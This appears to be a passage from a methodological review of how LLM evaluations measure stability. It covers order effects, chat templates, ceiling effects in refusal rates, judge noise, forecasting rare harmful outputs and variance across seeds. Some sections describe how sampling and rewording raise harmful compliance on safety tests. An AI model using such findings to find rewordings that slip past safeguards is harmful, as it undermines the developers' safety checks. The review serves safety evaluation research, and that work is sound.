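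The researchers ran the questionnaires in 250 random orders at temperature zero. Rerunning the same order at that setting should give nearly the same ratings every time, but the same statement often got different ratings when the order changed. Larger models varied less, but even those with more than 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3.

Tosato and colleagues call this substantial instability. A model that rated a statement 5 in nine orders out of ten and 4 in the tenth would have a standard deviation of 0.3. That is modest for one statement, but an average of 0.3 could include some statements that varied much more. The larger models' ratings also moved toward the ends of the scale, which can reduce variation without making the underlying behavior steadier.

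They also tested 100 paraphrases of each statement, which a language model wrote and two of the researchers checked. In the four models with at least 50 billion parameters, paraphrasing produced significantly more variation than reordering alone. It made no significant difference in the nineteen smaller models. The result for the large models is tentative because there were only four, but it suggests that a large model whose answers are stable across question orders may not be stable across wordings.

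In a separate experiment at a temperature of 0.6, ratings varied more when models reasoned before answering, or reasoned at greater length. Yet perplexity, which is low when a model assigns high probability to its own output, generally fell. The two results are compatible because the reasoning becomes part of the text from which the model computes its rating. A rating of 4 may have by far the highest logit after one line of reasoning, and a rating of 2 after another. A wide logit gap at the final answer therefore shows only that the answer is stable given the preceding reasoning.

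### An irrelevant passage

New content in a prompt can change a model's answers without making them less repeatable. Akimitsu tested 38 models on 60 economics problems, adding a second version of each with a *red herring*, a passage that looks relevant but doesn't change the correct answer. The typical passage added 37 words to a 226-word problem. Both versions came with and without a request for an explanation, making four variants of each problem.

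| Variant | Accuracy | Consistency over five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Plain problem | 55.2% | 0.860 |
| Red herring | 43.6% | 0.867 |
| Plain problem, explanation requested | 62.2% | 0.878 |
| Red herring, explanation requested | 49.1% | 0.869 |

The red herring lowered accuracy by about 12 points, and 37 of the 38 models did worse with it, but consistency hardly changed. The consistency score is (5 − *a*)/5, where *a* is the number of times the final answer changed over the five runs. A score of 0.87 means about two changes in every three sets of five runs.

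The score could not reflect the damage because it compares a model's answers only within a single variant. If a model answers 12 on all five runs of the plain problem and 15 on all five runs with the red herring, both sets get a perfect score, and 500 runs with the same answers would too. Any measure of spread within one prompt has this limitation, since the answers can change without becoming more varied. An evaluator can only detect the change by comparing answers across prompts or checking them against a known solution.

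The flat average also combines small changes in opposite directions. In the 17 models that reason by default, the red herring lowered consistency by 0.015. In the 5 models with no reasoning mode, it raised consistency by about 0.017. Accuracy fell by similar amounts in the two groups, 11.4 and 13.9 points respectively, and the difference was not statistically significant. Akimitsu concludes that models without reasoning repeat one wrong answer while reasoning models waver.

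The statistics support the direction of that difference, but each change is small, about one answer change in every 12 or 13 sets of runs. Some reasoning models also ignored the temperature setting, which may explain part of the difference. Even so, the models without reasoning became slightly more consistent while becoming less accurate, so an evaluator who treated consistency as a sign of competence would have misjudged them.

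### Short and long answers

Many tests of a model's values require it to answer with a letter or a number, while people who ask for advice usually get several paragraphs. Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, compared the values that models express in short and long responses to 1,360 everyday dilemmas, such as whether to confront a friend who keeps eating your food without asking. Each dilemma has two possible actions, and the dataset lists which of 301 values underlie each one.

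In the short format, the model named only an action. Nair and Wang then estimated the strength of each value with TrueSkill, an algorithm for rating players in team games. If a model keeps choosing the action that honesty supports, whatever other values are on either side, honesty's rating rises. In the long format, the model wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments in its own order of preference. GPT-4o identified the values in each argument, and a value scored higher the earlier it first appeared.

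In five model families, the values that models expressed in short responses correlated only weakly with those they expressed in long ones. Post-training improved the agreement modestly. The results also varied with the length of the long response. Those from 5 arguments agreed less with those from 10 or 20 than the results from 10 and 20 agreed with each other.

Nair and Wang also drew ten long responses at a temperature of 0.9 and compared the order of values between every pair of samples. The samples agreed more after post-training, and the correlations were statistically significant for most models, with OLMo 7B as the exception. A model can therefore rank values similarly from sample to sample and still rank them differently in another format.

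The contrast has limits. With up to 301 values, a correlation of about 0.11 is already statistically significant, so significance alone does not show close agreement. Measurement noise also weakens the correlation between formats. If repeated measurements within each format correlated at 0.6, two formats reflecting identical preferences would still correlate at only 0.6. Noise probably explains part of the weak result for OLMo, whose samples already disagreed with each other.

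The two formats also measure preferences differently, one through decisions and the other through the order of arguments as labeled by another model. All the models tested had fewer than 10 billion parameters. The study is good evidence that these short tests can't substitute for long responses, but weaker evidence that the models have no consistent values.

### The order of the options

The order of the options can also make answers misleadingly stable in forced-choice tests. In *PriceBench*, Kireyev (2026) had 28 models choose among New York hotels from cards listing price, stars, reviews and other details. Each of the 3,600 tasks appeared in two orders. At temperature zero, five small open models picked the first-listed hotel 88% to 100% of the time.

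Kireyev then sampled from these models at a temperature of 0.7. Four of the five still picked the first hotel in 89.2% to 99.3% of cases. The fifth, Qwen3 0.6B, dropped to 52.2%, but its choices had almost no relation to the hotels' features. An evaluator who showed each pair in only one order could have mistaken the other four models' stable tendency to pick the first option for stable tastes in hotels.

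The models that responded to the hotels' features did better. Kireyev gave six of them four other prompt formats, and wherever the data allowed an estimate, none switched between favoring and avoiding cheaper or better-reviewed hotels. But the strength of these preferences varied greatly. The extra price that Phi-4 Mini's choices implied for one more point of review score fell from $1,020 to $147 when the model reasoned before answering. For Gemma 2 9B, it rose from $70 to $215 when the prompt described a client. The direction of the preference seems to reflect a fairly broad disposition, but each dollar amount applies only to the prompt that produced it.

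*Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) reports a similar result from swapping options A and B. The estimated preferences of three larger models stayed about the same, although some order bias remained. The smaller models' choices depended so much on order that the researchers could not fit a preference model to them.

The usual remedy is to present both orders and average the results, but averaging can make a habit of choosing one position look like neutrality. Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, gave nine models 18 value dilemmas, with 20 runs in each order. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered B in all 20 runs of both orders. Since B stood for a different value in each order, the average was exactly 50%, the same as for a model with no preference. Claude Fable 5 changed its letter when the labels changed, choosing the same value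 in 93% of runs.

Won and colleagues call a dilemma *position-locked* if the most common letter is the same in both orders. A model that picked letters at random would appear locked on about 34% of dilemmas by chance. The researchers also computed an index of how strongly a model favors one side, from 0 for an even split to 1 for the same choice every time. They tested three models through the clients in their original benchmark and again under other conditions:

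| Model | Original client, locked / index | Direct API, locked / index | Reasoning enabled, locked / index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61% / 0.34 | 39% / 0.66 | 22% / 0.64 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 50% / 0.48 | 28% / 0.79 | 17% / 0.67 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 100% / 0.06 | – | 22% / 0.63 |

In the original benchmark, DeepSeek looked almost perfectly neutral, but it gave the same letter in both orders on every dilemma. With reasoning enabled, its choices mostly followed the content. Opus also had more locked dilemmas than chance would explain in the original client, while Sonnet's 50% was not clearly above chance. Won and colleagues argue that a low index means nothing until the evaluator has ruled out a position habit, which requires checking the letters separately for each order. They don't treat the results with reasoning as the models' true values.

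Differences in which side two models favor are more robust, because a locked model averages close to 50% and so can't appear to take a side. Several disagreements between companies' models, such as those between Grok 3 and GPT-5.5, remained after the check.

A hidden system message may explain part of the difference between clients. Won and colleagues added a system message typical of AI agents to direct API requests and changed nothing else. Opus refused to pick a letter in 85 of 720 runs without the message and never refused with it. Its probability of choosing a given value also shifted by an average of 17 percentage points, and Sonnet's by 13.

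The language of the prompt affected how often Opus reasoned before answering. With reasoning enabled, it did so in 562 of 720 runs when the dilemmas were in English, but in only 150 of 717 when they were in Korean.

*Utility Engineering* (2025) interprets order effects more favorably. A forced choice doesn't allow "neither" as an answer, so always picking A may be how a model expresses indifference. In one comparison, GPT-4o picked A in both orders, but switched its choice when the sum of money offered rose to $10,000 or fell to $1,000. If this interpretation is correct, the 50–50 average accurately records the model's preference.

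An evaluator can distinguish indifference from a position habit by making one option much better. An indifferent model should then start to prefer that option, while a model with a habit should keep picking the same position. By this test, the position-locked models in PriceBench mostly had a habit. Prices in the hotel pool ranged from $45 to $1,650 a night, and Llama 3.2 1B picked the first hotel every time. Two Llama models with 8 billion parameters rarely picked the second hotel, and when they did, price had a weak effect. Opus is harder to classify because reasoning could weaken a habit or turn indifference into a preference.

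*Utility Engineering* also reports that order effects become rarer as models get larger. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) found mostly small order effects, except in GPT-5 mini. It favored the last-listed option by 23.3 percentage points in yes/no questions, but the first-listed one by 15.8 points when it restated its view in an open format. So an order effect in one format doesn't predict even the direction of the effect in another.

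A habit of picking the same letter can't explain Mixtral's 96% accuracy in Beacon unless nearly all the better replies had that letter. A model that always answered A would score 50% if A were the better reply half the time.

### Dispositions that depend on the template

A defender of the usual stability check can point out that a deployed assistant always runs inside a template. If the assistant refuses a certain request at every temperature under its standard template, users who send that request will get refusals. What the model would do without the template is irrelevant to them. The model does have a disposition to refuse, and the template is part of what triggers it.

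The evidence on bare prompts supports this defense. The templated model in Yun and colleagues' experiment was better at mathematics, and the untemplated outputs in Kwon and Zou's data sometimes became repetitive. A developer who trains a model with a template and tests it without one may be measuring its response to an unfamiliar format.

This defense covers only the parts of the prompt that stay the same in use. The template does, but system messages differ between products, and the wording, order of options and requested format differ between users. A shared template therefore doesn't justify generalizing from stability on one wording. To predict what users will get, an evaluator needs the deployed template and system message and a sample of the ways people actually ask.

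Some broader claims need evidence from outside the chat template. One is a claim about the weights themselves, which matters to anyone who fine-tunes an open model or runs it in another format. Another is the claim that post-training gave the model a general value, since it may instead have produced a response that depends on the layout of a dialogue.

Chat templates can also distort comparisons between models. The default Qwen template in Yun and colleagues' test includes a system message that calls the model a helpful assistant created by Alibaba Cloud, while the Llama template has no such message. If Qwen gave more helpful-sounding answers than Llama at every temperature, that message could be the cause. A customer choosing between the two models as configured could ignore this, but a researcher comparing how the companies trained them would have to run both with the same system message.

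## Scores at the ceiling and labels too coarse to move

Changing the temperature, template or wording can alter a model's behavior without altering its score. The measurement misses the change when the score is so close to its limit that it can hardly move (a *ceiling effect*), or when the labels are so broad that quite different responses get the same one.

### Why extreme rates look stable

Suppose a model refuses a request with probability *p* on each independent run. The variance of this yes/no outcome is p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5 and shrinks to zero at either end. Two runs agree if both are refusals or neither is, so the chance of agreement is

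$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 1 - 2p(1-p)$$

| Refusal rate | Variance | Two runs agree | Ten runs agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.250 | 50% | 0.2% |
| 80% | 0.160 | 68% | 11% |
| 90% | 0.090 | 82% | 35% |
| 98% | 0.020 | 96% | 82% |
| 99.8% | 0.002 | 99.6% | 98% |

If a model refuses 98% of the time, two runs agree 96% of the time, whatever the reason for the high refusal rate. The agreement follows from the refusal rate, so reporting it as well adds no evidence of stability.

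Some published consistency scores are rescaled versions of this formula. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 agents five times on each task in two benchmarks. They score an agent's consistency on a task as (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the share of runs that succeeded. This equals twice the two-run agreement, minus one, so it is 0 for an even split and 1 when all runs have the same outcome.

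An agent can therefore get a high consistency score by failing the same tasks every time. In Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the least accurate agent solves 16.7% of tasks and has a consistency of 0.80, while an agent that solves 50.3% has a consistency of 0.55. Rabanser and colleagues note that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones, and suggest this is because larger models have more ways to solve a task. Part of this pattern could come from the formula even if the number of ways made no difference, because weaker agents have more tasks that they almost always fail.

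The score still contains some information that average accuracy does not. If the second agent had a 50.3% chance of solving each task, its consistency over five runs would average about 0.2. Its actual consistency was 0.55, which means it solved some tasks nearly always and others hardly ever.

An earlier version of the score, described in Princeton's *Methodology*, tried to remove the effect of the success rate by dividing the variance between runs by p̂(1 − p̂). For yes/no outcomes, these two quantities are equal except for a small-sample correction, which made the ratio slightly larger than 1. The score was one minus this ratio, with negative values set to zero, so every task on which the runs disagreed scored zero. The team adopted the current formula after four readers pointed out the mistake.

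No other correction would have worked either. Pellett and Valbuena (2025), in *Disentangling dispersion from mean reveals true heterogeneity-diversity relationships*, studied measures of spread in ecology, where many quantities have fixed limits. Values have less room to spread when their average is near a limit, so they divide the variance by the product of the average's distances from the two limits. For a quantity between 0 and 1 with mean *μ*, this gives

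$$\delta = \frac{\sigma^2}{\mu(1-\mu)}$$

On a single yes/no item, the variance is exactly μ(1 − μ), so δ is always 1. An evaluator who knows the rate μ can learn nothing more about stability from that item's labels, except from any pattern in the order of the runs.

With graded scores, two sets of ratings can have the same average but different spreads. *Does Intraindividual Variability of Personality States Improve Perspective Taking?*, a psychology study, recommends adjusting the spread of a person's repeated self-ratings for their average, since someone near the end of the scale has little room to vary. The same correction would suit the personality ratings Tosato and colleagues collected for large models, because those ratings moved toward the ends of the scale.

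A model can give the same wrong answer every time, so *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a test of medical reasoning, reports how often all attempts return the same verdict separately from how often they are all correct.

### Changes that labels and averages hide

Many judges assign a graded score and then apply a cutoff. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge that scores the harmfulness of a response as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and counts a response as harmful at 0.75 or above. If a higher temperature moved every response from 0 to 0.5, the share counted as harmful would still be zero.

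Taking the most common label from several runs similarly hides changes. If a model's refusal rate on one prompt falls from 95% to 75%, other responses become five times as common, but the majority label over five runs is still "refused" 90% of the time, down from 99.9%.

An average over many items can stay nearly constant while the results on individual items change. *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, ran the same configuration of the model GLM-5.1 five times. The model's overall quality score averaged 67.28 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 0.94. Of the 32 test points, 15 passed formal verification in all five runs and one failed in all five, but the other 16 had mixed results.

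Rabanser and colleagues measure robustness to tool failures by dividing an agent's accuracy with simulated failures by its accuracy without them, and cap the ratio at 1. Eight of the 15 agents in the tracker score 1.00, including one that solves only 16.7% of tasks. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge this ceiling effect. Scores on their test with reworded instructions still vary, from 0.76 to 0.96.

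### Refusal labels across 20 configurations

In *The Instability of Safety*, first posted in 2025 and revised in October 2026, Erik Larsen measured how often sampling settings change a refusal label. Four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters responded to 876 harmful requests from two public test sets. Each model received every request in 20 configurations, with five seeds at each of four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0), and the four models produced 70,080 responses. The models used their default chat templates, with no system message and no truncation. Claude 3.5 Haiku labeled each response as refusing, partly complying or complying.

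Larsen's *Safety Stability Index* (SSI) is the share of a prompt's responses that have its most common label:

$$\text{SSI} = \frac{\max_c n_c}{20}$$

where $n_c$ is the number of responses with label *c*. If 17 responses refuse, two partly comply and one complies, the index is 0.85. Larsen calls a prompt unstable if its index is below 0.8.

| | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
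|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses that refuse | 78.5% | 79.3% | 92.5% | 81.3% |
| Mean SSI | 0.965 | 0.944 | 0.938 | 0.938 |
| Prompts below 0.8 | 6.7% | 10.4% | 11.8% | 12.0% |
| Label changes, all 20 runs | 18.4% | 27.3% | 27.7% | 26.3% |
| Label changes, five runs at T = 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% |
| Label changes, five runs at T = 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% |
| Label changes, five runs at T = 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% |
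| Label changes, five runs at T = 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% |

Between 18% and 28% of prompts changed label at least once, depending on the model. This share rises with the number of runs. A prompt that the model refuses 98% of the time has a 10% chance of showing a change in five runs and a 33% chance in 20. These overall shares therefore can't be compared with the figures for single temperatures or with studies that used a different number of runs.

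The choice of summary measure also affects how stable the models look. Between temperatures 0 and 1, the share of prompts with a label change rose from 7.8% to 19.4% on average across the models, while the mean SSI fell only from 0.977 to 0.942. The compliance rate was lowest at temperature 1, at 3.0%. Larsen suggests that responses at that temperature may have been less coherent and so less often really answered the request. An evaluator who tracked only compliance would have thought the models became safer and missed that their labels became less predictable.

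Merging labels hides some of the changes. With three labels, 24.9% of prompts changed label on average. The share fell to 17.8% when Larsen counted partial compliance as compliance, and to 11.4% when partial compliance counted as refusal. More than half of the prompts that changed label therefore moved only between partial compliance and refusal.

Larsen also sorted the prompts into categories by keyword. The 15 self-harm prompts had a mean SSI of 0.990, and none was unstable. The 112 copyright prompts had a mean SSI of 0.568 and a compliance rate of 45.9%, and 89.3% of them were unstable. Larsen's explanation is that safety training gives clear guidance on self-harm but leaves it unclear whether reproducing copyrighted text is harmful. The exact figures may not be reliable, because the unstable prompts in the copyright, hacking and misinformation categories alone would number about 132,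 more than the paper reports for any single model.

The two categories differ largely in their rates. An SSI of 0.990 over 15 prompts means about three dissenting labels in 300, so the self-harm prompts are at the ceiling. They could become noticeably less secure without enough labels changing to show it. The copyright prompts have rates near the middle, where even a small change in the model's probabilities would change many labels.

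### Variation in the model and noise in the judge

Some of the label changes came from the judge. At temperature 0, Qwen2.5 gave identical responses with all five seeds on 154 prompts, but the judge still assigned mixed labels on nine of them. For Llama 3.1 8B, it did so on one prompt out of 643. The judge ran at its default temperature of 1.0, so its labels were also sampled.

Qwen2.5's label changed at temperature 0 on 81 prompts, and the judge's inconsistency accounts for at least nine of them. If the judge was equally inconsistent on the other 722 prompts, it would account for about 51 of the 81, and numerical differences between runs would account for the rest.

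Small judging errors matter because a single wrong label in 20 counts as a change. A judge that mislabeled a random 1% of responses would produce apparent changes on 18% of prompts even if the model always behaved the same way. That is about the total Larsen found for Gemma. An evaluator can't interpret such a figure without knowing the judge's error rate, though some or all of Gemma's changes may be real.

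A second judge, Llama 3.1 70B, labeled the responses of two of the models. It agreed with Claude on 89.1% of 35,005 responses. The ceiling also inflates this figure, because refusals were so common that the judges would have agreed on 71% of responses by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.62. The judges agreed far less often on the two rarer labels. For example, of the 2,915 responses that Claude marked as complying, Llama marked 1,417 as complying and 940 as refusals.

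When Larsen kept only the responses on which both judges agreed, the share of prompts with a label change fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. Larsen warns against attributing the whole drop to judge noise. Judges tend to disagree about borderline responses, so leaving those out also removes real variation in the model's behavior.

The increase with temperature is better evidence that the models varied, because the judge and its instructions did not change. Judge noise might still grow somewhat, though, if higher temperatures produce more borderline responses.

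### How much of the link with compliance is arithmetic

Within each model, prompts with higher compliance rates had lower stability, with rank correlations between −0.47 and −0.70. Larsen concludes that models are less consistent on borderline requests. Much of this correlation follows from the definition of the index. With only two labels and a compliance rate *c* below one half, the SSI is exactly 1 − *c*, so the rank correlation among such prompts would be −1 for any model, even one that complied at random with a fixed probability for each prompt.

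The relationship reverses above a compliance rate of one half, but few prompts can have rates that high when the models refuse 79% to 93% of the time. Partial compliance weakens the correlation further, because a prompt on which a model alternates between refusing and partly complying has a compliance rate of zero and a low SSI. The observed correlations are therefore no evidence that the models' responses vary more than the rates imply.

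Pellett and Valbuena found a similar artifact in data on breeding birds in Catalonia. The number of species had seemed to peak where elevation varied moderately. After they corrected the measure of variation for average elevation, the number of species rose steadily with variation.

Larsen's data do support two conclusions that the formula doesn't guarantee. First, single prompts often have intermediate compliance rates. The low scores rule out the possibility that a model complied with 46% of copyright requests by always complying with some prompts and never with others, because every prompt would then have an SSI of 1.

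Second, the models differ in more than their average refusal rates. Gemma refused least often but had the highest stability. Its mean SSI of 0.965 means that 3.5% of its responses fell outside the most common label for their prompt, while 21.5% were not refusals. At least 18% of its responses were therefore full or partial compliance on prompts where that was the usual outcome. Gemma and Qwen3 differ in which prompts they usually refuse, and Gemma's responses to the same prompt are more consistent.

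### What repeated zeros allow

A behavior that never appears in a test may still have a substantial probability. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of no events in *n* independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

$$p_{\text{max}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Runs without an event | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
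| 20 | 13.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

For more than about 30 runs, 3/n is a good approximation.

In Larsen's study, 3,050 of the 3,504 combinations of prompt and model had no complying response in 20 runs. For any single one of these combinations, the compliance rate averaged over the four temperatures could still be as high as 13.9%. Larsen recommends at least three samples per prompt because, for Llama 3.1 8B, the majority label of three runs matched that of all 20 on 95% of prompts. Three runs may be enough to find the majority label, but if a model complies 10% of the time, they would include no complying response 73% of the time.

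The bound applies only to the conditions sampled. Three hundred runs of one prompt with no failures put an upper bound of about 1% on that prompt's failure rate. One run on each of 300 prompts, again with no failures, puts the same bound on the average rate across prompts of that kind, but one prompt in a hundred could still fail every time.

Very low rates matter when a model has many users. A behavior that occurs in 1 of 10,000 uses on average would occur about 100 times in a million uses, but 300 test runs would miss it 97% of the time. At a rate of one in a million, a service with a million queries a day would average one occurrence per day, with a 63% chance of at least one on any given day.

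Angell and colleagues report that safety tests that use only greedy decoding can miss behavior that appears under repeated sampling. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem.

### Forecasting rare behavior

An evaluator would need about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing, at least once, a behavior that occurs in 1 in 10,000 runs. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to forecast such behaviors from smaller tests. The method measures each prompt's *elicitation probability*, the chance that a response to it will show the behavior. Two prompts with elicitation probabilities of 1 in 100 and 1 in a billion can both go ten runs without producing the behavior.

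Much of the risk in a large deployment often comes from the few prompts with the highest probabilities, so the method forecasts how high those probabilities will be. It first converts each probability *p* into a score, −log(−log p). Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, suggests that among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score often falls linearly as that score rises. The researchers fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to a larger number of prompts.

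Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −log p for the highest-risk prompt by a constant factor. Suppose the highest probability is one in a million among 100 prompts and one in 10,000 among 1,000. Then −log₁₀ p falls by a third, from 6 to 4. If it falls by a third with each further tenfold increase, it will be 2.67 for 10,000 prompts and 1.78 for 100,000. The forecast probabilities are about 0.2% and 1.7%, far above the highest probability in the test.

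Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models with model-written requests for hazardous information. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, rising to 86% when they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000. The average error across all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

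For most of these tests, the researchers used token probabilities to calculate the chance of one fixed answer. This takes a single pass through the model but misses other wordings of the same information. In a smaller test, they sampled 100 to 500 responses per prompt and looked for a keyword. The average error in that test was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, but the probabilities were much larger, which leaves less room for error on a logarithmic scale.

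The forecasts assume that future prompts will resemble the test prompts, and the method relies on only ten of them. The experiments also used simulated deployments, which were at most about a thousand times the size of the test. The results support using the method to decide where to test further, but a low forecast is weak evidence that a behavior is absent.

Angell and colleagues estimate the probability of a rare response to a single prompt with *importance sampling*. They alter the model's internal activity so that harmful responses become common, sample from the altered model, and weight each response by how much less likely it is under the original. If the altered model gives a certain response half the time and the original gives it once in 10,000 runs, each occurrence gets a weight of 0.0002, and the average over all samples is 0.0001. They estimated rates near 1 in 10,000 from 500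 samples. The method requires access to the model's weights.

They also had another model reword each of 309 requests in 25 ways, without trying to defeat the safeguards. The estimated probabilities often changed by several orders of magnitude. Picking the highest of 25 estimates exaggerates the change somewhat because it favors overestimates, but ordinary sampling confirmed that the highest-rated rewordings produced harmful responses sooner. A precise rate for one prompt is therefore a poor guide to the rate for other wordings.

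Judge errors limit the accuracy of all these estimates. If a judge wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless responses, a true rate of 1 in 10,000 will look like 11 in 10,000. Evaluators have more need to check flagged responses individually when the behavior is rarer.

A graded score makes it possible to estimate the probability of rare behavior in stages. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate how often prompts cause extremely long or repetitive output, using as few as 200 evaluations and no access to the model's internals. They keep the prompts with the most severe results, generate similar ones, and repeat the process with a higher threshold each time. If each round keeps the top tenth, and 30% of the prompts after three rounds pass the final threshold, the estimated probability is 0.1³ × 0.3, or 3 in 10,000. With yes/no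 labels, the researchers could not tell which of the unsuccessful prompts had come closest to the final threshold.

Eshra and colleagues use greedy decoding, so their probabilities describe variation between prompts, not between runs. Their prompts are strings of tokens generated by a mathematical procedure, and they caution that the results do not estimate how often users would see the behavior. The results are more useful for comparing models under the same conditions.

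### Moving the measurement off the ceiling

The simplest remedy is to use harder items, on which the two replies are closer in quality. In the Beacon check, Mixtral answered 72 of 75 items correctly at every temperature. If the better reply's logit were 8 higher than the other's, a rewording that halved the gap would still leave the better reply with a probability of 98%. Harder items would reveal a change of that size.

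The same change in the logit gap between "refuse" and "comply" moves a refusal rate near 50% much more than one near the ceiling. Suppose a change of wording lowers the gap by 1 on two prompts, one with a refusal rate of 98% and the other with a rate of 50%. If the model samples at temperature 1 and these are its only two options, the first rate falls to about 95% and the second to about 27%.

| | Refusal rate before | Refusal rate after | Expected refusals in 20 runs |
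|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt near the ceiling | 98% | 95% | 19.6, then 18.9 |
| Prompt near the boundary | 50% | 27% | 10, then 5.4 |

The model's preference shifts equally on both prompts, but 20 runs would rarely reveal the first shift and often reveal the second. For small shifts, the rate p changes in proportion to p(1 − p), which is small near 0 and 1, so extreme rates look stable.

An evaluator can find boundary items by doing a pilot run and keeping the items with mixed results. The main test then needs fresh runs, because some of these items will have had mixed results by luck and will look more stable the second time. Boundary items help detect whether a setting or wording has an effect, but their average overstates how often ordinary users will see variation. The evaluator should therefore report that average separately from results on a representative sample.

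If the answer is a single token and the model's token probabilities are available, the evaluator can read the gap directly. One calculation per wording is then enough to detect a drop from 3.9 to 2.9, even though the label hardly ever changes. For longer answers, the evaluator can measure the probability of a few typical openings, but may miss others that lead to the same behavior.

Graded scores are the main option for long answers from models that don't reveal their probabilities. A judge could rate how much help a response gives on a scale from 0 to 100, and the evaluator could compare the whole distribution of ratings between settings. But a finer scale also picks up more judge noise. The evaluator can have the judge rate identical responses several times, as in Larsen's check, to find how large a difference in ratings must be before it can be attributed to the model.

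## How to separate sampling noise from other variation

A benchmark score can change because the decoder sampled different tokens, or because the test used different questions, wording or graders. Rerunning the same test measures only the effect of token sampling. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a simple way to separate that effect from the variation between questions.

Miller treats the *n* questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger pool. Let *x* be a model's average score on one question over endless reruns, and σ² the variance of its score between reruns of that question. The variance of the model's mean score is then

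$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{s}) = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(x) + \mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]}{n}$$

Var(*x*) is the variance between questions, which is large if the model does much worse on some questions than others. E[σ²] is the average variance within a question, which comes from sampling.

Suppose a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the pool of questions. The variance between questions is then 1/12, and the average variance within them is 1/6. With 100 questions and one run of each, the standard error of the score is 5 points. Running every question several times and averaging the results reduces only the variance within questions. Two runs per question lower the standard error to 4.1 points and six lower it to 3.3, but getting it below 2.9 requires more questions, no matter how many times each is run.

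An evaluator who runs this test ten times would estimate from the spread of the scores that their average has a standard error of 1.3 points. That is correct for these 100 questions, but the standard error for the pool they came from is 3.2 points. A claim about how a model handles a kind of request should use the larger figure.

### Why lowering the temperature does not help

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to remove sampling noise, unless the low temperature is itself the subject of the study. In Miller's example, a model answers true/false questions in one token, and at T = 1 its chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. Greedy decoding rounds each chance to 0 or 1, so the model always gets a question right if the chance was above one half and always gets it wrong otherwise.

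| | Variance between questions | Average variance within questions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1 | 1/12 | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| Greedy | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |

The greedy reruns now agree perfectly, but the total variance hasn't changed. All the variance that was within questions is now between questions, where averaging over reruns can't reduce it. With 100 questions, the standard error stays at 5 points however often the evaluator repeats the greedy run, while repeated runs at T = 1 could have lowered it to close to 2.9.

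Greedy decoding can also bias the score. Suppose the chances of a correct answer are spread evenly from 1/3 to 1 across questions. The model then averages 67% at T = 1 but 75% under greedy decoding, which always answers correctly on the three quarters of questions where the chance is above 1/2. The variance between questions rises about fivefold, from 1/27 to 3/16. If the test measured refusals instead of correct answers, an evaluator using greedy decoding would overstate the refusal rate at T = 1 by 8 points, and repeated runs would not reveal the error because they would all give the same result.

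*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found the same tradeoff in real data. Wang compared pairs of models at temperatures of 0.2 and 0.8 on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about short Python programs. At 0.2, most of the noise came from differences between questions, while at 0.8 most of it came from sampling. The total noise was similar at both temperatures. It usually followed a simple formula based on accuracy, but chain-of-thought answers deviated from the formula at low temperature.

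### How much scores move between seeds

The variation between seeds depends heavily on the size of the test. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine small reasoning models with 20 seeds each at a temperature of 0.8. Two of their three mathematics tests, AIME'24 and AMC'23, have 30 and 40 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 or 2.5 points. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points across seeds. The top of that range is hard to reconcile with independent runs, because 30 yes/no problems give a standard deviation of at most 9.1 points. The largest figures are probably the gaps between the best and worst seeds.

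Several research groups reported that further reinforcement learning improved a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but on AIME'24 the improvements were within the range of variation the original model showed across seeds. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend averaging at least ten runs on tests of this size.

They also varied the temperature from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and found that average accuracy moved by up to 15 points. If single runs have a standard deviation of 6 points, eleven averages of ten runs each would span about 6 points by chance alone, so temperature probably had a real effect in the cases where accuracy moved the most.

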